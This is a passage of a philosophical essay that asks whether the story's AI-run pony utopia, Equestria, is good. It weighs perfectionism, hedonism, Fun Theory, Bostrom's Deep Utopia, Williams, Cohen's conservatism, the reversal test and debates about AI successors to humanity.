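Perfectionism, as the philosopher Thomas Hurka developed it in *Perfectionism* (1993), gives a reason for including certain items on the list. It holds that people live well when they highly develop the abilities central to human nature. Hurka emphasises theoretical and practical reason, along with a healthy body. Someone exercises theoretical reason well by knowing general truths that explain many others, and practical reason by carrying out complicated plans over a long time. Equestria offers extraordinary opportunities for both. Ruth could spend ten thousand years on a single theory. Lars has the same opportunities but uses hardly any of his abilities, so a perfectionist will think his life is going badly however much he enjoys it.

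John Stuart Mill reached a similar judgement in *Utilitarianism* (1861), although he was a hedonist. He thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". In his view, one pleasure is higher than another if nearly everyone who knows both would choose it over any amount of the other. According to Mill, the fool disagrees with Socrates because he knows only his own side of the question.

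Mill's test is awkward for critics of Equestria, because its former humans have lived both on Earth and as ponies, and Ruth, who remembers both lives, prefers the second. Lars also had the chance to pursue higher pleasures, and he chose drink. Mill anticipated people like Lars. He said that the capacity for nobler feelings is a tender plant that dies easily without nourishment, so someone who has sunk into lower pleasures may no longer be able to enjoy the higher ones and is no longer a competent judge. This is plausible of Lars after a few centuries of parties. But if Mill disqualifies everyone who chooses the party, he can't then cite the agreement of the remaining judges as evidence that the party is worse. Ruth's testimony has a different problem, because the machine altered her a little when she uploaded. And Mill's contrast between a dissatisfied Socrates and a satisfied fool doesn't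 fit her, because she is closer to a satisfied Socrates.

Parfit had a related worry about losing the best things in life. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (2004), he imagines an enormous population, called Z, whose lives are barely worth living. They never suffer, but they have only "muzak and potatoes" (muzak is bland background music). If only total happiness mattered, a large enough Z would be better than ten billion people with superb lives. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Reflections on repugnant conclusion* (2023), Parfit describes how a world might gradually become like Z. Mozart's music is lost in the first step and Haydn's in the next, then Venice is destroyed, and so on. Each step adds enough people to raise total happiness.

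Parfit tentatively answered with perfectionism about outcomes, the view that a change is for the worse if one of the best things in life is lost, even if the change brings the people it affects a great net benefit. Taken literally, this would forbid giving up Haydn's music to cure any number of people in agony, which is hard to accept. The view is more plausible for choices like Parfit's, where nobody suffers either way.

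Equestria is very different from Z, since its residents have long and varied lives. A machine with a planet's worth of computing material can easily store every note Mozart wrote, but there might eventually be nobody who wants to listen. If residents' tastes drifted over a million years until everybody preferred something simpler, a machine that served preferences would have no reason to prevent this, whereas a perfectionist would think something terrible had happened. Many people would agree that Mozart's music is among the best things and still wonder who gets to decide what else is.

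### Losing one part of what people value

Yudkowsky goes further in *Value is Fragile* (2009), arguing that what people value has many parts and that a future could lose nearly all its worth by losing one of them. He imagines a mind that shares almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind has all the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. He also imagines a machine that makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though he isn't sure such a machine is possible.

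Yudkowsky says he would welcome a future with strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But he expects that a future cut off from human values would be dull, like a universe full of paperclips.

His claim depends on how the parts of value combine. If ten equally important parts simply add up, losing one costs a tenth of the total. If they multiply, losing one costs everything. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but he says that only some losses are fatal, which suggests a mixture such as

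V = c × n × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₈)

where c stands for consciousness, n for novelty, and each x for some other good, all between 0 and 1. With everything at its maximum, V is 8. Without one of the ordinary goods it is 7, and without consciousness or novelty it is 0.

Consciousness is plausibly necessary for a future to have any value, since without it there may be nobody for whom things could go well. The case that novelty is necessary is weaker. A hedonist can say that the replayed experience is just as good the billionth time as the first, provided it feels the same. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom*, the economist Robin Hanson asks whether this is the human idea of boredom or only Yudkowsky's own. He points out that plenty of people seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. Another reader compares players who enjoy the same racing game thousands of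 times with those who always need a new adventure. If they are right, novelty is one good among many, and a future without it would be somewhat worse but far from worthless.

Others have argued that boredom won't be lost, because any intelligent machine needs something like it. A machine that never tries anything new will miss better ways of reaching its goals. *In Praise of Boredom* answers that a machine whose only goal was paperclips would look for better methods only while searching helped it make more of them, then use the best method forever. Humans also want novelty for its own sake.

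Celest-A.I. has no trouble with any of this at first, because it serves people who already dislike repetition. The danger comes when it edits them. Yudkowsky points out that if the part of a brain that holds some value is destroyed, nothing remains that would want that value back. A resident who has lost the taste for discovery won't miss it, and the machine will record that resident as satisfied. So a lack of complaints shouldn't reassure us, at least from residents whose minds have changed in this way.

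### What a good future would need

Yudkowsky also wrote a series of essays, which he calls Fun Theory, on what people might enjoy in a world without hardship. According to LessWrong's *Fun theory* page, its aim is to preserve curiosity and the love of learning while avoiding the boredom that greatly enhanced minds could feel once they had exhausted every challenge.

In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky considers the prediction that machines will do all the work and people will play computer games. Games have difficult parts, so there will presumably be programs to help players through them. One programmer would then be making the game harder while another made it easier, and if the second succeeded, the player would be left looking at a screen that says "YOU WIN" forever. Yudkowsky concludes that a good future would remove tedious work to make room for better work, and that people can reasonably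 care about how they reach a goal as well as about reaching it.

One reader objected that people keep their past as memories, so a final state that includes those memories should be as good as the whole life that led to it. In that case, Celest-A.I. could give David a memory of spending years learning magic and skip the years. David would have good reason to refuse, since he wanted to do the learning and the memory would be false. The objection is convincing only to someone who thinks nothing matters except how a life seems to the person living it.

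*Leveling up fun*, by Brandle, Wu and Schulz, offers some evidence that people enjoy a moderate challenge most. It tested the theory that this is because people learn fastest at intermediate difficulty, and the prediction fitted nearly 1.8 million players' votes on levels from a puzzle game, a racing game and a platform game. A machine that knew each resident's abilities could set the difficulty perfectly, so the finding supports the optimiser as much as its critics. The votes also concern short games that people chose to play, so they are weak evidence about whether a life needs challenges with serious consequences.

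*31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky's summary of the series, adds that people should grow stronger over time and do interesting things with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they understand. They should get smarter fast enough to make sense of their earlier experiences, but not so fast that they can't absorb the change. They should plan their own futures in a world with stable rules that are the same for everyone, and not live as the "sculpted material" of more powerful gods. Equestria meets some of these conditions. David works at his magic, and the machine seems to prefer changing surroundings to changing minds, as Yudkowsky recommends. But it designs each shard around its residents and arranges events to suit them, so David can never be sure how much of his success is his own.

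Machines far superior to humans could be a problem even if they treat people well. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky discusses the Culture, a rich and mostly happy society in the novels of Iain M. Banks, where vastly superior machines called Minds run everything important and citizens ask them for whatever they want done. Yudkowsky compares this with C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children supposedly defeat the White Witch but the magical lion Aslan is really responsible. He asks readers whether they would prefer to remain the main characters if they could have the same health, wealth and freedom without the Minds. He would keep superior minds out of human affairs and let people gradually grow into greater minds themselves, or else create new people who don't feel overshadowed.

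One reader of the essay argued that the Culture needs its Minds to stop power-hungry people from ruining the Culture for everyone else. Another pointed out that if people can grow into Minds, someone will get there first and overshadow the rest. Yudkowsky could answer the first reader by having an unconscious machine prevent conquest and murder and leave everything else alone. The second is harder to answer, because holding back the people who grow fastest would frustrate them. Celest-A.I. openly appears in person as the ruler of the country. A desire theorist might say that a better optimiser would hide from anyone who disliked being overshadowed. That would protect their feelings, but they would still live in a world where someone else decided everything important.

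### Taking part and growing up

The Oxford philosopher Tasioulas argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) that if welfare is an end state, such as pleasure or preference satisfaction, a person can be well off while doing nothing. A government could produce that state by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. Tasioulas thinks that successful engagement in valuable pursuits is at the core of welfare, and that people need to take part in decisions about their common life. He is criticising the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in Tasioulas's view assumes that the right thing to do is whatever best fulfils human preferences.

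The desire theorist can again say that people want to take part, so the optimiser will let them. This reply works for climbing a mountain or writing a novel, but less well for self-government. Tasioulas values democratic participation partly because it affirms that citizens are free and equal. In Equestria, Celest-A.I. decides what happens to the planet and the galaxy, and the residents have no say. It could hold elections, but they would be a game unless it was bound to obey the result, and then it might not be able to maximise its score.

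Tasioulas also doubts that there is always a best outcome to aim for. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery without being the best possible career for them, because several others may be no worse and their merits may not be comparable on one scale. If so, there may be no single world with the highest s(w, p) for Ruth, only several, none better than the rest. The machine could choose one at random, but Tasioulas thinks people have good reason to make such choices themselves, because they form their characters by making them. This objection seems to me stronger than his better-known one about prejudiced preferences, because it applies even to people with admirable preferences.

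Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a more generous version of the view that satisfying someone's preferences isn't enough. In an online argument about whether a powerful AI would be kind to humans, he said he might pay five dollars for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but would rather spend it satisfying them in a way that led the fish to grow into greater beings and learn the meaning of friendship. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that ordinary kindness includes asking the creatures, and trying something else if they dislike the help. Soares thought it was easy to ruin people by giving them power before wisdom, as when a teenager with a foolish philosophy can commit to it permanently.

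Parents think this way about children, and few people would call a parent kind for meeting a toddler's every preference while keeping him a toddler. But Soares said that his hopes for the fish were entangled with the rest of his values, so he may have been describing the company he would like more than what is good for a fish. His plan for the fish also closely resembles Equestria, where a superior being raises lesser ones to a new form of life and teaches them friendship. Anyone who admires the plan needs to explain why humans should object to the same treatment.

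### What is left to do when nothing needs doing

Even residents with good taste and a say in their affairs might find that nothing they did mattered. Bostrom examines this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024) by imagining a world where technology has met every practical need. *David Udell's Shortform* explains that machines in such a world would make even leisure unnecessary. Nobody would need to study, because a machine could put the knowledge straight into their head, and a pill could replace exercise. Most of what people do, even for fun, has some further purpose, and in Bostrom's world there would be an easier way to achieve it.

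Bostrom offers five answers, each adding something to the one before. The first is that people could feel pleasure all the time, which would be enough for a hedonist. The second adds what he calls experience texture. People could take delight in beauty or in understanding something profound, rather than feel a featureless glow. That would satisfy several items on Parfit's list, though people could enjoy all of it passively.

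His third answer is activity that people do for its own sake. Someone who dances because she likes dancing loses nothing when a machine can dance better. But many activities that people say they enjoy for their own sake are enjoyable partly because they make people feel useful. A gardener may enjoy digging less when the beans would have grown perfectly without him.

Bostrom therefore adds artificial purposes. People can set themselves goals that count only if they reach them by their own efforts, like climbing a mountain without a helicopter. The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and he thought people in a utopia would spend their time playing games. Hurka argued in *Games and the Good* (2006) that achieving something difficult can be valuable even when the goal itself is trivial. If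 he is right, an artificial purpose can provide real achievement. But a player who can quit at any moment without losing anything may find it hard to care. *31 Laws of Fun* warns that an easy way round a challenge makes it feel less real, even to someone who never takes the easy way. A machine could make people care more by strengthening their desire to reach the goal, or it could let them commit themselves so that they can't back out.

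Bostrom's last answer, and I think his best, is that other people's wishes and traditions can give people purposes. If Ruth's old friend wants a cake that Ruth baked herself, no machine can bake it for her. If Ruth promised her dying father to finish his history of their village, only she can keep the promise. Purposes like these don't depend on scarcity, and Ruth doesn't have to invent them. They do depend on other people whose wishes matter to her, so it matters who those people are and where their wishes came from. They are also small compared with curing a disease or ending a war. Some people will find them enough, and others will feel that they came too late for anything important.

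### Living forever without getting bored

People may also run out of purposes. Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life would inevitably become tedious. His example comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who has used an elixir to remain 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her. She has become cold and indifferent, so she refuses another dose and dies.

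Williams's explanation relies on what he called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living. Wanting to raise a child or finish a symphony can be such a desire. Other desires, such as wanting a toothache to stop, depend on being alive anyway. Williams thought that someone with a settled character would eventually use up her categorical desires. If her character changed enough to produce new ones, it would be doubtful whether the future she was hoping for was still hers. A resident of Equestria who took up a new project every ten years would need ten million projects to fill a hundred million years.

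John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that many pleasures are repeatable, because people don't tire permanently of good meals, music or sex if they leave enough time in between. A reader of *In Praise of Boredom* makes the same point about strawberries, which may not be as good as the first time but needn't get any worse if eaten every six months. This is convincing about meals but less so about the projects Williams had in mind, since nobody can discover the same theorem every six months without forgetting it. Residents who become more intelligent can take on theorems that were beyond them before, although Yudkowsky points out that they will also get bored faster.

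Celest-A.I. can solve the problem more quickly by removing the boredom. A hedonist who has checked for side effects would accept this solution. Many critics find it worse than the problem because people often learn something true from being bored. Williams observed that inattention can make one person bored and keep another from being bored. Suppose Celest-A.I. had edited Elina instead of letting her die. She would enjoy the same conversations for another three hundred years and no longer notice that they were the same. Her life would contain nothing more than before, and she would be unable to see what was wrong with it.

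*Against Against Boredom* offers a deliberately simple moral theory that explains why someone might object to such an edit. In it, an agent tries to keep as many future states as possible within reach. Boredom helps this agent by pushing it to leave a comfortable routine before its options shrink. However, having many options isn't obviously good for someone who never uses them.

Some edits of this kind are unobjectionable. Nobody wants to be bored by breathing, and *In Praise of Boredom* allows that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably exempt some of its basic workings from boredom. A depressed man who no longer cares for music he used to love would be better off if a treatment restored his interest, because the music was good all along. It matters whether an edit helps a person appreciate something good or keeps her from noticing that nothing good is there. Celest-A.I. could presumably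 tell these edits apart, but its rules give it no reason to prefer the first kind, since both leave the resident satisfied.

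## The view that humanity should be kept as it is

Suppose Celest-A.I. made only the better kind of edit, so that residents never lost their taste for anything good, and that it made its offer honestly, created no companions to order and left the rest of the galaxy alone. Even Lars might eventually trade his party for mathematics. Some people would still think that something terrible had happened, because there would be no human beings left. They can accept that every resident lives well, perhaps better than any human ever has, so the ponies' reports of contentment don't refute their view. They can also accept that Ruth survives the transfer, and their objection doesn't depend on her own hope for humanity's future. They think humanity is worth keeping even if something better could take its place, and they give several quite different reasons.

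### Loyalty to one's own kind

In his posthumous essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Bernard Williams imagines that benevolent, reasonable aliens arrive who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence makes a society unstable, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, while others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Celest-A.I. closely resembles these aliens, although it pursues satisfaction rather than stability.

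Williams thinks the resisters' banner makes good ethical sense. We already act on loyalty to our species. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without first asking how clever they are. Williams holds that humans matter more to us. He doesn't claim that they matter more from the point of view of the universe, because he thinks the universe has no point of view. If it had one, he adds, it might well prefer the insects, which have evolved into so many species.

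Williams then asks how far the collaborators would go if they accepted only principles that any rational being could share. The aliens, who know our history well, might conclude from those principles that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. The collaborators might not agree, but they couldn't rule out that their reluctance was one more self-serving prejudice. He says the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

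This argument works well against anyone who wants to justify humanity's existence from an impartial standpoint, but less well against the improved Equestria. Williams compares the resisters to people defending Basque identity against a larger group that wants to absorb them. But suppose every Basque, honestly informed, decided to move abroad and speak another language. Someone loyal to the Basques would then have to choose between the people and their way of life. Ruth faces a similar choice. She can be loyal to every human she knows and go to Equestria with them. A resister who tells her to stay is asking her to be loyal to a kind of creature, which is harder to justify than loyalty to its members.

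Peter Singer is suspicious even of loyalty to individual humans if it rests on their species alone. He considers it a prejudice like racism to give a being's interests less weight because of its species, and he calls this "speciesism". In his view, what matters about a being is its capacity to suffer and its awareness of itself as living through time. A pony who remembers being Ruth has both capacities in full.

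Williams replies that favouring humans differs from racism in how people justify it. Racists who had to justify themselves seldom cited skin colour alone. They told false stories about intelligence and character, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such story. He also thinks Singer's impartial concern for suffering is inhuman if taken seriously, because anyone who felt every creature's pain at once would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet.

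However, a preference for humans can be wrong even if nobody feels the need to defend it. Williams notes that other animals can't ask us for a justification. Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who favours human enhancement, has changed the burning building example so that the people inside are permanently unconscious. Far fewer of us would feel obliged to mobilise everything to save them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, add a friendly alien in another room. They think we ought to save the alien before an unconscious human, but that we might permissibly save an ordinary human before the alien. Our reason would be the long history in which humans developed their abilities together, but it would be weak and apply only after we had met our duties to persons of every kind. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against both critics,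 including their complaint that species membership is arbitrary.

Shared history supports the resister's view less than it first seems to. Ruth and David, now ponies, took part in human history and remember it. If that history ties us to other humans, it ties us to them too. Partiality based on shared history is therefore a reason to favour them over strangers from another planet, but it gives little reason to keep them in human bodies.

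### An existing thing and a better replacement

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason for keeping humanity that doesn't depend on our being human. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. He holds that we have a reason to preserve an existing valuable thing beyond the amount of value it contains. People who would destroy a fine old building whenever a slightly finer one could replace it are treating the building as a mere container for value.

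The reason can lose to other reasons. With v(h) for the value of humanity as it is, v(e) for the value of Equestria, and c for the extra weight of keeping what exists, Cohen's view allows the replacement only if

v(e) − v(h) > c

Cohen gives no numbers, but suppose v(h) is 100 and c is 20. If Equestria is worth 115, the optimiser should leave humanity alone. If it is worth 130, the optimiser may go ahead, although everyone should regret what is lost. The extra weight, c, belongs to whatever already exists, so after the change it counts in favour of the ponies. So although the optimiser should not create an Equestria worth 115, once it exists nobody should turn the ponies back into humans worth 100, or even into improved humans worth 130.

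Cohen himself applied the idea to human nature. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) quote him asking whether he would want genetic engineers to eliminate envy. He would not want them to remove all our bad features, because those features are part of what makes humans the particular creatures we cherish. His reasons for preserving human beings are that they have a certain kind of value and that "they are us". He also describes a man who gradually replaces defective bits of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, and calls this "surely a ghastly scenario".

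The argument has an advantage over most appeals to human nature because it doesn't have to explain why evolution, which does not select for our welfare, would have produced the best possible creature. The same argument would support keeping hooves if we had evolved with them.

It is less clear what we would be keeping. Cohen accepted that All Souls, his Oxford college, would change, but he wanted it to remain what it is. The college has added plumbing and electricity over the centuries and is still All Souls, but a glass tower in the middle of the quadrangle would spoil it. As Pugh and colleagues point out, humans have also changed. Average scores on intelligence tests rose for generations and violence declined, and hardly anyone laments either change. Perhaps turning into ponies would spoil humanity as the tower would spoil the college. But if that change took twenty thousand years, and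 each generation approved of the next small step, it would be hard to say when humanity had stopped being what it is.

A more serious difficulty is that Ruth is herself one of the existing valuable things. In ordinary human life, everyone dies and is replaced within about a century, and ageing destroys much of what people value in themselves well before that. Pugh and colleagues conclude that Cohen's principle supports drugs that extend life, since these preserve a valuable person. By the same reasoning, it may support uploading, provided that Ruth survives it. A conservative then has to choose between preserving humanity as it is and preserving particular people, because on Earth humanity continues only as its members die and are replaced.

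The conflict might disappear if Celest-A.I. left some humans as they are. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo could carve a better statue than his David, in one case by destroying the David and in another by using leftover stone. Cohen's principle gives no reason against using leftover stone, and Celest-A.I. has a galaxy of other material to use. But this would work only if some people preferred to stay human, and in the story nearly everyone eventually leaves. Celest-A.I. could keep humanity going only by refusing the last few thousand applicants or by raising new children to be human, and those children would grow up hearing about Equestria and might want to leave too.

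Several philosophers doubt that Cohen's examples support a special reason to conserve. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) explains many of them by counting historical significance as a value, which would make the new statue worth less than the old one. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces the reason to the pain of losing things we have become attached to. If that pain were the only source of the reason, Celest-A.I. could remove the reason by painlessly dissolving the attachment. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2022), Jacob Nebel prefers a version of conservatism in which the reason depends on what happens to the valuable object itself. A machine couldn't remove that reason by changing the people who care about the object.

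### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that much of the opposition to changing humans comes from status quo bias, the mistake of judging something better because we already have it. In one experiment, some students received a decorated mug and others a bar of chocolate, and then everyone could swap. Because the gifts were assigned at random, about half the students should have wanted to swap, but roughly 90 per cent kept what they had. They may have grown fond of their gifts, which isn't a mistake. A survey of electricity customers in California is harder to explain that way. Among those with a reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred the service and price they had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among the customers with the less reliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it, and only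 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord's test takes a change that someone thinks would be bad overall and considers a change in the opposite direction. If the objector thinks this would be bad too, they are claiming that the present position is better than anything on either side of it. Few positions are, so the objector needs to explain why this one is. If no explanation is available, there is reason to suspect bias.

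Human form has many parts, and some vary by degree, such as how nimble our hands are. Most people would think it bad if everyone's hands became clumsier. Someone who also objects to making them nimbler would need a reason to keep them as they are. Evolution might have tuned our hands perfectly, but for a life without keyboards or surgery. People might have to replace their tools and rewrite their piano exercises, but only once, and the benefits would be permanent. The change could also have unforeseen effects, but these could include benefits as well as harms.

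A second version of the test takes all these answers into account. In it, a disease slightly stiffens everybody's fingers, and a treatment permanently offsets the stiffness. Years later the disease dies out, and people's hands become nimbler than ever before. Hardly anyone would want to stiffen them again. If it is good to leave the nimbler hands alone, it is hard to see why it would have been bad to produce them had the disease never existed.

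The test therefore seriously weakens the idea that our form is already the best one, but it doesn't apply to becoming a pony. Someone can consistently welcome nimbler hands and reject hooves, and becoming a pony has no opposite change to compare it with. Bostrom and Ord limit the test to continuous quantities and say that its results are less definite for very large changes. They also accept that keeping things as they are is sometimes best. If everybody became four inches taller, for example, we would have to alter doors and clothes and gain nothing. Clarke (2016) thinks the test is useful in even fewer cases.

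Cohen wanted to keep humanity because it exists and is valuable, which is a reason against changing it in either direction. He never said it was at a peak. Nebel (2015) argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that this kind of reason allows many preferences for the status quo to pass the test, although stronger reasons may outweigh them. But the experiments weaken Cohen's evidence. If students are reluctant to part with a mug they got a few minutes ago, we should expect people to feel that humanity ought to stay as it is, whether or not Cohen is right.

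Suppose our ancestors had always been talking ponies, and a machine could make us human, with bare skin and fingers. A follower of Cohen should resist becoming human as firmly as they would now resist becoming a pony. Anyone who would accept the change must think the human form is good for some reason besides the fact that we already have it.

### Goods that fit human abilities

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that whether something is worth having depends partly on what kind of being has it, so experiences that humans rightly value may be worth nothing to another kind of being. He objects to radical enhancement, which takes abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans, but not to moderate enhancement, which lets people get more out of human activities.

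Suppose Ruth plays chess with an old friend every Sunday, and neither can see more than a few moves ahead. If she becomes able to see how every game must end, chess will bore her as noughts and crosses bores adults. She may also lose interest in detective stories, gossip and most conversation with anyone who hasn't changed as much as she has. She will presumably find other pleasures in the company of minds like her new one. But Agar thinks the present Ruth has little reason to give up things she rightly values for things that would be good only for a different kind of being.

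Bostrom and Ord compare radical enhancement with growing up. Children lose their delight in peekaboo and gain abilities they couldn't have imagined, and we don't pity them for it. Agar can answer that the adults around a child already live the kind of life she is growing into and can prepare her for it. That is a real difference, but it would shrink once some people had been enhanced and could tell others what it was like. Bostrom and Ord concede that a large enough change might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the original one.

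The bigger problem for Agar is that his argument applies equally to people who have already changed. If goods are relative to abilities, the new Ruth's pleasures are as good for her as chess was for the old Ruth. Existing humans would then have a reason to decline the offer, but nobody would have a reason to call the resulting world worse. Agar's argument also has little bearing on bodily changes such as hooves. David, who learns magic at a human pace, keeps nearly everything Agar wants to protect.

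### Equality, human nature and dignity

Jürgen Habermas, Francis Fukuyama and Leon Kass all wrote against genetic enhancement in the early 2000s. People often mention them together, but their arguments would count against different versions of Equestria.

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Habermas points out that children can argue with their upbringing and eventually reject it, but they can't argue with genes that their parents picked. He feared that a child with chosen genes would be unable to see herself as the author of her own life, or as the equal of the people who designed her. He objects to someone else choosing the design, however good it is. His objection therefore applies to a foal born in Equestria, but not to Ruth, who made her own choice. One reply is that no child can argue with genes that came by chance either. Bostrom and Ord add that parents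 already influence what their children are like, for instance by choosing a partner, and that anyone who opposes more control should say whether less would be better.

Fukuyama, a political scientist, argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on a nature all humans share. He called it Factor X, meaning whatever remains of a person after we set aside accidental features such as wealth and skin colour. If engineers changed it in some people, he thought, the rest might lose their claim to equal treatment. He worried about breeding some people "with saddles on their backs" and others with boots and spurs, an image he borrowed from Thomas Jefferson. This worry doesn't fit Equestria well, because everyone there becomes a pony and no resident is placed above the others. The extreme inequality is between the residents and Celest-A.I., and keeping human bodies wouldn't reduce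 it. Fukuyama's worry would apply if some residents became vastly more intelligent than others, though they could still agree to give equal rights to anyone able to understand and claim them.

Kass, a physician and philosopher, would object even if everyone changed freely and by the same amount. He thinks human dignity belongs to a life in which people have bodies, work hard for their achievements and eventually die. In *Life, Liberty and the Defense of Dignity* (2002), he argues that people take their lives seriously because time is short, and that nobody can be courageous without having something to lose. Residents of Equestria, who recover from "dying" after a trip to the hospital, would have little of this dignity. Kass chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, whose report *Beyond Therapy* (2003) warned against getting superior results "only by compromising our humanity".

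As Bostrom and Ord recount, the council came close to applying the reversal test to its own argument in that report. It asked whether, if very long lives are worth less, we have already extended life too far and should reverse some of the past century's gains. The council said it would not favour this and did not consider the present lifespan ideal, but it never explained why both longer and shorter lives would be worse. Kass's point about courage is better, but it supports keeping some real danger in life, which Celest-A.I. could arrange for ponies as easily as for people.

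Kass also wrote, in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), that disgust can express a wisdom we cannot fully put into words. That may sometimes be true, but many people once felt disgust at interracial marriage, so we need some other way to tell wise disgust from foolish disgust.

### If the ponies were elves

Disgust and ridicule probably account for part of the reaction to the story. Suppose Hanna had written "friendship and elves", and people woke up tall and graceful, with pointed ears. Many readers who laugh at the ponies would be undecided about becoming elves, and a few would agree to it. Yet both versions end *Homo sapiens*, and both could contain the same friendships and magic lessons.

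Williams notes that films make friendly aliens furry or cute so that audiences know whom to trust. He then imagines benevolent aliens whose faces seethe with what seem to be worms, and who want to live rather closely with us. By his standard, ponies are easy to accept. If Hasbro's cartoon had been about friendly maggots, a machine could have satisfied people's values just as well through friendship and maggots, but far fewer readers would have called the result a utopia.

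But the residents don't share these reactions, because the transfer gives new arrivals pony tastes and nobody in Equestria finds a pony ridiculous. Our embarrassment on their behalf is therefore a poor guide to whether anything valuable has been lost. One way to find out how much the body's shape matters is to consider it separately from the mind.

| Argument | Pony body, human mind | Human body, mind far beyond ours |
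|---|---|---|
| Williams: loyalty to our kind | Applies if the body makes someone one of us | Applies if a shared way of thinking does |
| Cohen: keep existing value | Applies | Applies |
| Agar: goods fit abilities | Hardly applies | Applies strongly |
| Habermas: designer and designed | Applies if someone else chose | Applies if someone else chose |
| Fukuyama: basis of equal rights | Applies weakly if everyone changes | Applies strongly if only some change |
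| Kass: dignity | Applies strongly | Applies if effort and death disappear |

These objections would all still apply if the machine offered to make people elves instead of ponies. But only Cohen and Kass, and Williams on one reading, object much to ponies as such. More than a pony, Agar and Fukuyama should fear a resident who looks like an ordinary woman but thinks a million times faster. This suggests that readers who find the hooves the worst part of the story are reacting mainly to how silly they are, or out of an attachment like the one Cohen describes.

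### Successors who are not human

People now have the same disagreement about artificial intelligence. Elon Musk and Larry Page, a founder of Google, had an early version of it at a party in 2013. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Page thought that machines surpassing humans would simply be the next stage of evolution and accused Musk of favouring his own species. Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

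Since then, some people have openly welcomed non-human successors. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and events company, argues for building a "worthy successor", an intelligence "so capable and morally valuable" that we would gladly let it determine the future in our place. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in September 2025 that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans was inevitable. He thought we could choose whether to be horrified by such beings or proud of them as "our offspring".

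Sutton's comparison assumes that our successors would follow us as children do, but parents usually hope to live alongside their children for decades. If someone proposed to replace the population of Portugal with cleverer machines, saying that the Portuguese could be proud of the machines would reassure nobody, and it is hard to see why the plan would be better if it covered everyone. Joe Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) makes a related distinction between killing people and deciding how the rest of the universe is used. Much of the debate is about whose preferences should shape the galaxies, but when a machine kills everybody, the problem is the killing rather than its use of spare matter. Carlsmith notes that a strict utilitarian could also want to kill everyone and use the material for something happier.

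Opponents of succession don't always care about human form. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the firmest, fear that a superhuman machine would leave a universe in which nobody is happy about anything. But in *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they aren't sure they care much whether our descendants a billion years from now have two eyes or five. They want the galaxies full of "entities who care about one another, having fun".

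In June 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel on a *New York Times* podcast whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, then said that the question contained many others. When Douthat pressed him on whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes, but then spoke of transforming the human body into an immortal one. Listeners made fun of his hesitation, but the question does need to be split up, because people can disagree about what counts as survival. Sutton would count Ruth as a survivor of the human race even as a pony, while Cohen might see her as evidence that it had ended.

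## Does it matter that the world is virtual and arranged for its inhabitants?

Even if Ruth still counts as one of us, she lives inside a computer, in a world that a machine designed for her and keeps adjusting. Some readers think this makes her life hollow, however much she likes it. They may be objecting that her world is virtual, that it is arranged for her, or both. These are separate objections, because a virtual world could be left to run by itself, and someone could arrange a physical town, including its residents. The hero of the film *The Truman Show* (1998) grows up in a town like that, without knowing that it is a television set. Discussions of both objections usually start with the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined three machines, although most people remember only the first.

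### Nozick's three machines

In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) describes a tank in which you float while scientists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two years. While inside, you don't know that you are in the tank. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out.

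Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into his experience machine, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. We also want contact with something deeper than a world that people have made.

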